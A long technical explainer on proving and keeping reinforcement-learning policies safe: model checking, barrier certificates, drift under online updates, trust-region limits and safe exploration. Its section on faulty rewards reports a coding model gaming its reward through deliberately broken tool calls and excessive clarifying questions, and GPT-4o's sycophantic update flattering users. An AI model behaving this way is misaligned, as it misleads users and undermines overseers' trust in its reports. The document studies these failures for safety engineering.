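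Wide limits make the result useless, so Bacci and Parker keep splitting a region until the probabilities within it vary by less than a chosen amount. The limits also depend on the shape of the regions and on whether the calculation uses a shortcut that merges a region into a larger one already visited. For a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the upper limit on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular regions and the shortcut. Without the shortcut it was 0.006, and with octagonal regions it was 0. The policy was equally safe in all three calculations, so a high upper limit doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe.

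For a car keeping a safe distance behind another over 7 steps, the limit ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes of computing to 0.031 after 152 minutes. For balancing a pole over 6 steps, it was 0.057 after about 70 minutes. These were typically the longest periods the method could check within three hours, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The environments also had no randomness, so the only uncertainty came from the policy sampling its actions.

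### Proving safety with a risk score

A barrier certificate avoids listing states or regions. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, somewhat like a risk score. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the standard conditions, for some number γ between 0 and 1:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state
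- B(x) ≤ γ in every starting state
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x) in every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the next state

If all four hold, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − γ. This is because, across many runs that each stop on entering an unsafe state, the average of B starts at or below γ and, by the last condition, never rises. B is at least 1 in every stopped run, so at most a fraction γ of the runs can have stopped. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

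For a policy that samples, the expectation has to include the draw of the action:

E[B(x′) | x] = Σ_a π(a|x) × E[B(x′) | x, a]

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) defines its certificates for stochastic policies in this way. Many other methods assume one fixed action per state, so their proofs don't apply to a policy that samples its actions.

Certificates without a time limit run into the same difficulty as the Crazy Climber question. Suppose the vehicle meets ordinary pallets forever, and let b be the value of B before each one. The last condition requires 0.0049 × 1 + 0.9951 × b ≤ b, which holds only if b is at least 1. The guarantee is then a safety probability of at least zero. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, observe that safety over unlimited time is hard to achieve for most practical systems.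 Researchers therefore also use certificates for a fixed number of steps T. In the simplest version, B may rise by up to β per step on average, and

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + βT

where x₀ is the starting state. For the vehicle, B can be 0 before a collision and 1 after it, with β equal to 0.0049. Over 20 encounters, this limits the collision probability to 9.8%, close to the true 9.4%. Over 204 encounters, the limit reaches 100%, while the true figure is 63%.

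A valid certificate can also be far too pessimistic. In an example from Oumer and colleagues, a number x starts between 2 and 2.3, and at each step it halves and receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Values from 1.6 to 1.9 are unsafe. Without noise, x would be at most 1.15 after one step, so only noise of about nine standard deviations or more could make it unsafe, and the probability of that is below one in 10¹⁸. Yet the best third-degree polynomial certificate guaranteed only a 0.6% probability of safety. A sixth-degree polynomial raised this to 10.8%, and a tenth-degree one to 38.9%. Oumer and colleagues propose combining several simpler functions, which gives tighter guarantees.

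Neural networks can represent more complicated certificates. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train one network as the certificate for another. They require the system to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. The certificate V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, and it must fall on average at every step until the system reaches the goal. A checking program tests these conditions on a grid of points and uses a limit on how steeply the functions can change to cover the space between the points. If it finds a violation, it either refines the grid or returns the point for further training.

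With ρ = 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million, so steeply that the grid becomes unmanageably fine. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. With this change and better limits on steepness, they proved the 99.9999% requirement on all four of their problems with two state variables, in less than three minutes on average. Their version of the older method took 12 minutes to prove just 80% on one of these, a pendulum. With three state variables, they proved 99.9999% on one problem and 99.99% on another. With four, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only 5 of 10 attempts.

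Training in this loop adjusts both the policy and the certificate. The proof therefore applies to the adjusted policy, while any earlier test results are for a different policy. Engineers who combine the two kinds of evidence should finish the proof before testing.

Abate and colleagues suggest a way to get certificates with less work. Reinforcement learning often trains a second network to estimate the policy's future reward from each state. They prove that, with a suitable reward and a policy that meets its requirement with probability 1, subtracting this future reward from a constant gives a valid certificate. So far they have confirmed this on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the future reward exactly. A network's estimate would still need a separate check.

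### When the model is wrong

Mallik and Žikelić (2026) point out in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* that standard model checking assumes exact transition probabilities, which people rarely know. The vehicle's 1.2% collision probability on the wet floor depends on braking failing in exactly 1% of attempts. If the engineers know only that the brakes fail between 0.5% and 2% of the time, the collision probability could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.9%. They could then no longer show that the vehicle meets a limit of 1.5%, even though the single estimate is below it.

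Mallik and Žikelić construct certificates that hold for every value in such a range, and have tried them on simple random walks. Storm can also handle ranges, in models with interval probabilities (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). Neither approach accounts for anything the model leaves out, such as a second vehicle in the aisle. If engineers learn a certificate from data without a trusted model, its conditions may fail in states that the data did not cover. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring those conditions in service.

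### Memory and scale

Gross and Spieker's method requires a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Engineers can include a small memory in the state. A counter with nine values makes the list of states at most nine times as long, but a recurrent network with 64 internal numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, could make it 10⁶⁴ times as long. Most combinations of these numbers never occur in practice, but Marzari and colleagues explain that verifiers have no good way to identify the ones that can. A proof that includes impossible combinations may report dangers that don't exist.

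*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models by treating them as memoryless policies that see only the current state of a task. An ordinary language-model agent also reads its own earlier output, so that text is part of its state. This makes the states too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens.

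The number of states also grows quickly for physical machines. If engineers describe the warehouse vehicle by a pallet's position on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, 36 headings, 10 speeds and 10 loads, there are 36 million states. At the rate of the Crazy Climber calculation, about 32 milliseconds per state, building the chain would take 13 days. A second pallet would multiply the number of states by 10,000 and increase the time to about 366 years. Faster hardware and querying many states at once would shorten this, but a third pallet would multiply it by 10,000 again. The number of layers in the network matters much less here, since the program uses only its outputs. Bacci and Parker's method, by contrast, has to represent every neuron in its equations.

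When the calculation is too large or the environment's probabilities are unknown, engineers can return to sampling but keep the precisely stated requirement. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) run episodes, count how many satisfy the requirement, and update a probability distribution over the policy's true success rate. Because they start by treating all success rates as equally likely, they would need 29,955 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident of a success rate above 99.99%, one fewer than the standard formula gives.

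The published procedure also rejects a policy once the probability that the policy misses the target is high enough. With a target this strict, it would reject every policy after a single episode, even a clean one. The initial assumption gives any policy only a 0.01% chance of meeting the target, and one clean episode raises that to 0.02%. A tester would have to remove the early rejection or start from a more favorable assumption.

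### When the parameters change

A calculated probability, like a test result, applies only to one network and one set of sampling settings. If the temperature changes but stays above zero, the reachable states stay the same, so engineers who saved the network's scores only have to recompute the action probabilities and run the model checker again. If the network's parameters change, the engineers have to query it again in every state. This takes 22 minutes for Crazy Climber, so a policy that updates itself every minute would change 22 times before the queries finished.

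Certificates have the same restriction. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines a certificate for a particular system, policy and requirement, and studies how to reclaim guarantees after a change. An old certificate may still hold for a slightly altered policy, but its conditions must be rechecked.

Only the check without a policy remains valid however the parameters change, because it gives the worst result that any policy could produce in the modelled environment. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* adds that for properties such as reaching a collision, some deterministic policy without memory already attains this worst case, so sampling can't make it worse. Such a result would be ideal for a policy that keeps learning if the worst case were acceptable, but in Crazy Climber and Avoidance, the worst case was that a collision was certain. Engineers would have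 to restrict the available actions, for instance by making "continue" impossible in front of a pallet, before a guarantee for every policy could be useful.

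## How does online learning carry a policy away from what was validated?

When a policy learns online, it acts, the system records the rewards, and the learning algorithm changes the network's parameters. The changed policy then acts differently and produces different data for the next update. This cycle repeats, but only the policy at the start of the first cycle was validated.

### One update at the pallet

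Suppose the warehouse vehicle steers around an ordinary pallet and delivers its load sooner than usual. A policy-gradient method then changes the score of each action a by

Δz_a = η × A × (c_a − π(a|s))

Here η is the step size, A is how much better the run went than expected, and c_a is 1 for the action the vehicle took and 0 for the others. With the earlier scores of 5, 4 and 0, a step size of 0.5 and A = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

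| | Brake | Steer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.0049 |
| After the update | 0.564 | 0.430 | 0.0055 |

The run contained no information about continuing, yet the vehicle is now 11% more likely to hit the pallet. Braking had most of the probability, and when its score fell, softmax divided the probability it lost between the other two actions. In a real network, such an update also changes action probabilities in other states, because all states share the same parameters.

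The next batch of data will differ too, because the vehicle now steers past 43% of these pallets instead of 27%. It will record more close passes and fewer stops, so the algorithm will have less data on braking to learn from.

### Noise in the updates

A learning algorithm estimates the direction of improvement from a small sample of recent experience, called a minibatch, so each update depends on the sample. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this effect in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. They updated each trained policy for a simulated walking robot with many different minibatches and recorded the return after each update. The standard deviation of these returns was 106 for the Ant robot, 234 for Hopper, 265 for HalfCheetah and 799 for Walker2D.

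Jabs and colleagues suspect the critic, a second network that predicts returns. The algorithm uses these predictions to identify runs that went better than expected. For Walker2D, the spread of the predictions hardly followed the spread of the actual returns. Penalizing predictions with extreme tails reduced the standard deviation to 196 for Walker2D and 58 for Hopper, but raised it to 413 for HalfCheetah, where the critic was already more accurate.

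Published learning curves often hide such swings, because researchers plot a moving average. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, plotted the unsmoothed scores of a standard algorithm on a pendulum-balancing task. The policy reached the maximum score of 1,000, but some later updates ruined it. They proposed keeping the old policy until a statistical test on ten episodes of each policy shows that the new one has a higher average return. This made training steadier, but ten episodes will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

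A policy can also change a lot while its score stays the same. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied programs that learn a value for each action in Atari games and take the action with the highest value. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the top action to change in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000 updates, but the measured number was about one. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states.

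Most of these changes were swaps between actions with different effects, and they continued when the researchers held the training data fixed. Only replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced them greatly, which suggests that large networks carry over too much from a minibatch to unrelated states. Schaul and colleagues consider churn useful in training because it makes the program try different actions. For a policy in service, churn means an unchanged average score is poor evidence of unchanged behavior. Policies that always take the top action are especially exposed to churn, because a tiny change in two nearly equal values switches the action completely, whereas it would shift a sampling policy's probabilities only slightly.

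### Rewards that push in the wrong direction

A faulty reward keeps pushing a policy in the same direction, unlike noise, which moves it in different directions from one update to the next. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give two examples from Composer, the programming model in the coding tool Cursor.

Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. It collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. The cycle is short because the data should come from nearly the same policy that the algorithm is updating.

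In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The results also describe typical use, so they provide little evidence about rare, damaging edits.

The first fault came from broken tool calls, which are badly formed requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 20% of the time. A proper attempt then averages −0.6, while a discarded broken call in effect counts as 0. Training on each failed attempt makes proper attempts at such tasks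 less likely. Because the probabilities add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though they never earn a reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

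Jackson and colleagues argue that feedback from real users is harder to game than a benchmark, because people with work to finish complain when the model cheats. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition failed in 2025, when users preferred a worse model.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

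OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the positive results more weight and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear from use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

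OpenAI retrains GPT-4o periodically rather than continuously, but user feedback worked in the same way as in online learning. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that had misled the training. When a test shares a fault with the reward, the behaviour that fault produces will tend to pass. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a flattering answer and regret the decision it encouraged only after their rating has entered the training data.

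### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Learning something new can damage an old skill even when the reward is correct. If the warehouse has no pallets on its floors for a month, the vehicle collects no examples of braking for one. Updates that make it faster in empty aisles change parameters that braking also depends on, and nothing in the new data corrects any damage.

*RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in simulated robot arms. A policy was trained on six tasks together and then on four more, one at a time. When the training used only data from the newest task, the policy lost almost all of its earlier skills, scoring 99.3 on a measure of forgetting where 0 means no loss. Mixing in ten stored demonstrations of each old task reduced the score to 4.9. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, so these numbers may not apply to learning from rewards.

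Some large robot models forget much less. Lin and colleagues note that *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found limited forgetting when reinforcement learning adapted models that had already learned from large collections of images and text. The training used data from the current policy and changed only a small set of added parameters. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. This is encouraging for systems built on such models, but a small network trained from scratch for one warehouse lacks the protection of that earlier learning.

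A network can also gradually lose its ability to adapt, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, but randomness seems to play a part. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity PPO loses. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to observations and actions in three control tasks. The noise sped up the loss in harder tasks but could help preserve plasticity in easier ones.

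Loss of plasticity can look like stability. If a vehicle's network barely responds to new data, its policy will drift little, and its operators may conclude that the validated behavior is safe. They would then discover the problem only when the brakes wear and the policy fails to adjust. How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, while real environments often change gradually, and that simulating gradual change greatly reduces the loss of plasticity.

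### Why small steps do not preserve a test result

Engineers can limit how far each update moves the policy. The method in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) searches for the policy with the best estimated improvement within a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the previous policy is at most a chosen number δ.

Suppose a validated policy failed in 1% of rollouts of 100 steps each, and the running policy now differs from it by an average KL divergence of 0.01 per step. The highest failure rate compatible with this follows in three steps:

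1. The chain rule adds up the divergences of the individual steps. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, so the divergence between the two distributions of whole rollouts is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0.
2. Sorting the rollouts into failures and successes discards information. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence.
3. If p is the old failure rate and q the new one, it follows that q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.0.

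With p = 0.01, the largest q that satisfies this is about 0.36, so a 1% failure rate in testing guarantees only that the running policy fails in at most about 36% of rollouts.

KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. The calculation above measures from the new policy to the validated one and averages over the states the new policy visits. Trust region policy optimization measures in the opposite direction, over the old policy's states, which gives a limit of 65%. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit of p + √(KL/2), or 72%, which holds in both directions.

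| Average KL per step | KL per rollout | Limit, new to validated | Limit, validated to new | Limit by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 8.1% | 12.8% | 23.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 36% | 65% | 72% |

These are worst cases. The running policy would fail 36% of the time only if its entire change in behavior went into making failed rollouts more common. Another policy at the same distance could fail less often than the validated one, because the divergence measures how much the behavior has changed, not whether the change is good or bad. To guarantee that the failure rate has at most doubled, to 2%, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.00004 per step.

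An average can also hide a large change in a rare state. If the vehicle meets a pallet in one step out of 1,000, an update could raise the probability of continuing there from 0.0049 to 0.99. The divergence in that state would be about 5 in either direction, but the average over all steps would be only 0.005, so a trust region of 0.01 would permit the update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* first proposes limiting the divergence in every state, then limits the average instead as a practical approximation, which performed about as well in the experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no limit on the total divergence of a rollout can limit the largest divergence in a single state.

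A trust region is measured from the previous policy rather than the validated one, so small permitted steps add up. For the vehicle that passes pallets with a mean clearance of 0.50 metres and a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to moving the mean by 1.4 centimetres. One such step towards the pallet raises the share of passes that scrape it from 0.135% to 0.21%. Ten steps in the same direction move the mean by 14 centimetres and raise the share to 5.6%.

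Divergence from the validated version grows with the square of the distance, so after those ten steps in the same direction it is 1.0 per pass, 100 times the limit on a single update. If the ten steps had gone in random directions, the divergence would average 0.1. A faulty reward that keeps pushing the policy in one direction can therefore carry it much further than noise can under the same limit.

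Engineers could instead penalize the policy's distance from the validated version. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general solution for a fixed reference policy π₀, in which each action's probability is proportional to π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/α), where α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the steps from adding up, but a large enough error in the reward can still overcome it. If a faulty reward makes continuing worth 5 points more than either of the other two actions, the vehicle continues with probability 0.42 at α = 1 and 0.013 at α = 5. A higher α also makes useful changes harder to learn.

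Trust regions do come with guarantees, but these concern the return. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves that one update can lower the expected return by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on later rewards and ε is the largest average gain or loss from the new choice of action in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, the highest possible return is 100, so this guarantee is empty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that trust-region steps usually improve performance in practice. That makes them a good way to train a policy, but not a substitute for testing the result.

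For language models, longer answers weaken the guarantees further. Li and colleagues consider answers of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. Under the classical theory, the estimated improvement could be wrong by up to 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. If the divergence over the whole answer is also only 0.01, their best bound reduces this to 8.2, which is still too large to be useful. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that changes to early tokens matter more because they affect all the text that follows, and proposes limits that depend on a token's position.

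### Training the same policy twice

Some operators occasionally train a replacement from scratch instead of updating the policy continuously. This removes accumulated drift, but the replacement can differ from the old policy more than any gradually updated version would. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing and colleagues compared ten training runs on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The standard methods achieved high returns, but the KL divergences between the resulting policies were very large. On one task, three policies made a two-legged robot start running in visibly different ways. One started with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

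Their remedy raises the policy's temperature wherever two critics in the same run disagree about an action's value. They prove that the divergence between two softmax policies is at most 2κ if both use a temperature of at least the largest difference between their action values divided by a number κ. One run has no access to the values that another run will learn, so they estimate this difference from the disagreement between the run's own critics.

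The method reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and all three robots in the example then started with the same wide jump. Because a higher temperature makes any two policies look more alike by making both more random, Hussing and colleagues also compared the actions themselves, which had become more similar too. At the strictest setting, one algorithm lost about 5% of its performance and another lost more than 10%.

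Even at that setting, the divergence was about 1 per state, 100 times the 0.01 in the calculation above. Over 100 steps it would add up to about 100. If a policy was validated at a 1% failure rate, any total above 4.6 means the changed policy could fail every time. KL divergence can exaggerate the difference, because it is large for two narrow distributions even when their means differ only slightly.

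### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Freezing a policy's parameters stops the policy from drifting, but the world around it can still change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal in service and its environment is too complex for it to have found the best policy beforehand. The paper lists four sources of change: the policy's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a ride-sharing system moves drivers around a city; outside conditions change; people revise their goals; and situations arise that never occurred in training.

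They demonstrate the argument with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A program that kept learning could still hold the pendulum upright, while frozen copies of the same program got worse as friction increased. Without rust, the frozen copies did just as well once training had converged. The test favors continued learning because its reward is always correct and its learner uses a linear value function, the type for which Schaul and colleagues found far less churn than for deep networks.

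Commercial results provide more realistic evidence. After online training, an earlier Cursor system for suggesting code as programmers type showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue, and the company ran extensive experiments before introducing it everywhere. These figures show that continued learning can improve results, but they don't measure how often it causes harm, and a poor code suggestion is much easier to undo than a collision.

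Behdin and colleagues also answer several objections:

- **Periodic retraining already adapts the policy.** They accept that this can count as continual learning but object that people usually decide when to retrain, so performance declines in the meantime.
- **Training on varied simulations makes a policy general enough.** They reply that this gives a better start but covers only the changes that designers anticipated.
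- **The reward may be missing or wrong.** They concede this one and limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy signal.
- **A fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly.** They answer that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or depends on people to intervene.

The third point is a larger concession than it appears, because Cursor and OpenAI both had plentiful feedback and skilled staff, yet discovered only afterwards that their signals rewarded the wrong behavior. The fourth answer shows that freezing a policy is risky, but not that continued learning is less risky. Behdin and colleagues recommend backup policies and constant monitoring, but they also advise treating saved models as evolving objects instead of fixed versions. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within a day because it still had the previous version.

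Some policies have little need to learn in service. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a frozen policy that beat champions of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its designers had an accurate simulator, and the game's rules and physics stayed the same. Digital health is the opposite case. A program that decides when to send someone a health message has few chances to learn about that person, who may delete the app if the messages annoy them. The available sensors and treatments may also change within a few years.

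For such systems, Gazi and colleagues recommend online learning during each deployment, followed by an analysis in which people revise the algorithm before the next deployment. An online learner can adjust how strongly it responds to a heart-rate reading, but somebody has to add a new sensor or change the program's goal.

Whether to freeze a policy depends on how fast conditions change and how often updates go wrong. Suppose wear raises a frozen vehicle's collision rate by 0.1 percentage points a week from a starting level of 1%, and engineers retrain and retest it every 20 weeks. Its average rate is then 2%. A vehicle that keeps learning stays at 1%, except when a bad update raises the rate to 20% for a week before anyone notices. The two vehicles have the same average rate if about one week in 19 is bad. If the engineers retrain and retest the frozen vehicle every 10 weeks instead, the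 break-even point falls to one bad week in 38. If they catch bad updates within a day rather than a week, the learning vehicle can have seven times as many of them and still match the frozen one.

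## How can exploration be kept from causing harm?

A policy that keeps learning in service has to explore, and the simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. The policy usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all available actions.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle does this with ε = 0.01. One of its three actions at a pallet causes a collision, so the random choice leads to a collision once in 300 encounters on average. The chance of at least one collision in 1,000 encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.01/3)^1000, or 96.5%. Learning does not lower this rate, because the vehicle makes its random choices without using what it has learned, including that continuing causes a collision. Engineers could halve ε after every 100 encounters, which would reduce the chance of at least one collision to 49%. But in each of the last 100 encounters,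 the probability of a random action would be only about 1 in 51,000, so the vehicle would be unlikely to try a neglected action that a change in the warehouse had made the best one.

### Why experience alone is not enough

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two possible arrangements.

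Safe exploration therefore requires a further assumption: that the agent's errors are recoverable, that it has prior knowledge, or that it can ask someone for help. Assuming that errors are recoverable is reasonable for a health app that sends an unhelpful message. In the Oralytics trial of toothbrushing prompts, the algorithm was allowed to randomise within fixed bounds. Assuming recoverable errors is not reasonable for a vehicle, because driving well afterwards cannot undo a crash.

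Many theoretical guarantees implicitly assume that errors are recoverable. Under these guarantees, a learner's average regret per step, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, tends to zero. An algorithm that causes √T collisions in T encounters can satisfy such a guarantee, even though that means 1,000 collisions in a million encounters. According to *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), no algorithm can combine vanishing average regret with a high probability of staying safe throughout unless it has further information. This holds even for bandits, learning problems with only one state.

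### Practising in a simulator

Physical systems often get their prior knowledge from a simulator. A warehouse vehicle, for example, can learn about collisions by hitting simulated pallets instead of real ones. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common practice of training a policy on a family of simulators so that it can cope with varied conditions, but warns that a robust policy may still not meet a real robot's safety requirements.

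A guarantee also needs a limit on the simulator's error. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the real next state differs from the simulated one by at most a known amount for each state and action. If a simulator predicts that the vehicle stops within 2 metres, and the prediction is wrong by at most 0.5 metres, the vehicle can safely brake 3 metres from a pallet. Engineers have to get the 0.5-metre limit from real measurements because the simulator cannot supply it. If a wet floor increases the error to 1.5 metres, the guarantee no longer holds.

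### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates harm from reward. The environment returns a cost c as well as a reward r at each step, and the learner has to find a policy that

maximises J_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

where γ is the discount on later steps and d is the cost limit. If a collision costs 1 and ends the mission, and there is no discount, d = 0.1 means that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision. A policy cannot buy extra collisions with faster deliveries, as it can when the reward function merely subtracts points for them.

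The limit applies to an average, so it permits individual missions to go badly. Most algorithms also satisfy it only at the end of training. A standard approach, the primal-dual method, maximises

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and raises the penalty λ whenever the measured cost exceeds d. Suppose the penalty starts at 0, and each collision saves time worth 2 units of reward. The vehicle collides on 60 of every 100 missions, and after each batch of 100 the algorithm raises λ by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25. Collisions stop paying only when λ reaches 2, after eight batches and 480 collisions.

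Wendl and colleagues took policies trained under deliberately altered physics and continued training them under the true physics of five simulated tasks. They recorded the largest cost at any point in training, not just the final cost. Their own method, SOOPER, stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, while the competing methods sometimes exceeded it. However, each cost was estimated by averaging 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even when the average did not.

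### Expanding what is known to be safe

Another approach starts with behavior known to be safe and extends it gradually. It often uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every input. The uncertainty is small near inputs the system has already tried and grows with distance from them. If f is the true function and z an input, then with high probability

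|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

for all inputs at once, where β is a number calculated from the data and the assumptions.

Suppose the vehicle detects pallets from 3 metres away and has never driven faster than 1 metre per second. The model predicts a stopping distance of 1.4 ± 0.6 metres at 1.5 metres per second and 2.5 ± 1.1 metres at 2 metres per second. In the worst case, the vehicle would need 2.0 metres to stop at the lower speed and 3.6 metres at the higher, so it may try only the lower speed. After several stops from that speed, the uncertainty for the higher speed shrinks to 0.4 metres. The worst case is then 2.9 metres, so the vehicle may try the higher speed too.

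Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to whole policies. They accept a policy only if it meets the cost limit under every plausible model of the environment. Since there are infinitely many such models, they draw M of them at random and check the policy against each one, using a slightly stricter limit. Their proof requires

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

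where δ is the accepted probability that no sampled model is close enough to reality, n is the number of state variables, and B limits how complicated the error in the initial model can be. The number φ grows as the sampled model has to match reality more closely. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, a system with one state variable needs 444 models, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but their proof does not cover the smaller number.

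The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that engineers know B, and that at least one policy is safe with some margin under every model plausible at the start. If these assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

Small safe steps may never reach the best policy. The vehicle can pass a pallet safely on the left or on the right, but every path in between hits it. If the vehicle starts with policies that pass on the left, it cannot gradually change them into ones that pass on the right without a collision. Vignola and colleagues therefore prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy only among those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

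In two simulated balancing tasks, their method met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that used only the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks. They then tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle, using neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. Starting from recorded real drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within the limit in three repetitions. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a limit above zero could still allow a light bump. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also reports hardware experiments on exploring towards a goal in unknown environments where the same action can have different results.

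### Exploring within a baseline's margin

Engineers often have a cautious policy they can give the learner, even if it only stops the machine. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that a learner given a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit can, with high probability, keep to the limit throughout training. If such a policy exists but the learner isn't given one, the method only bounds the total violation.

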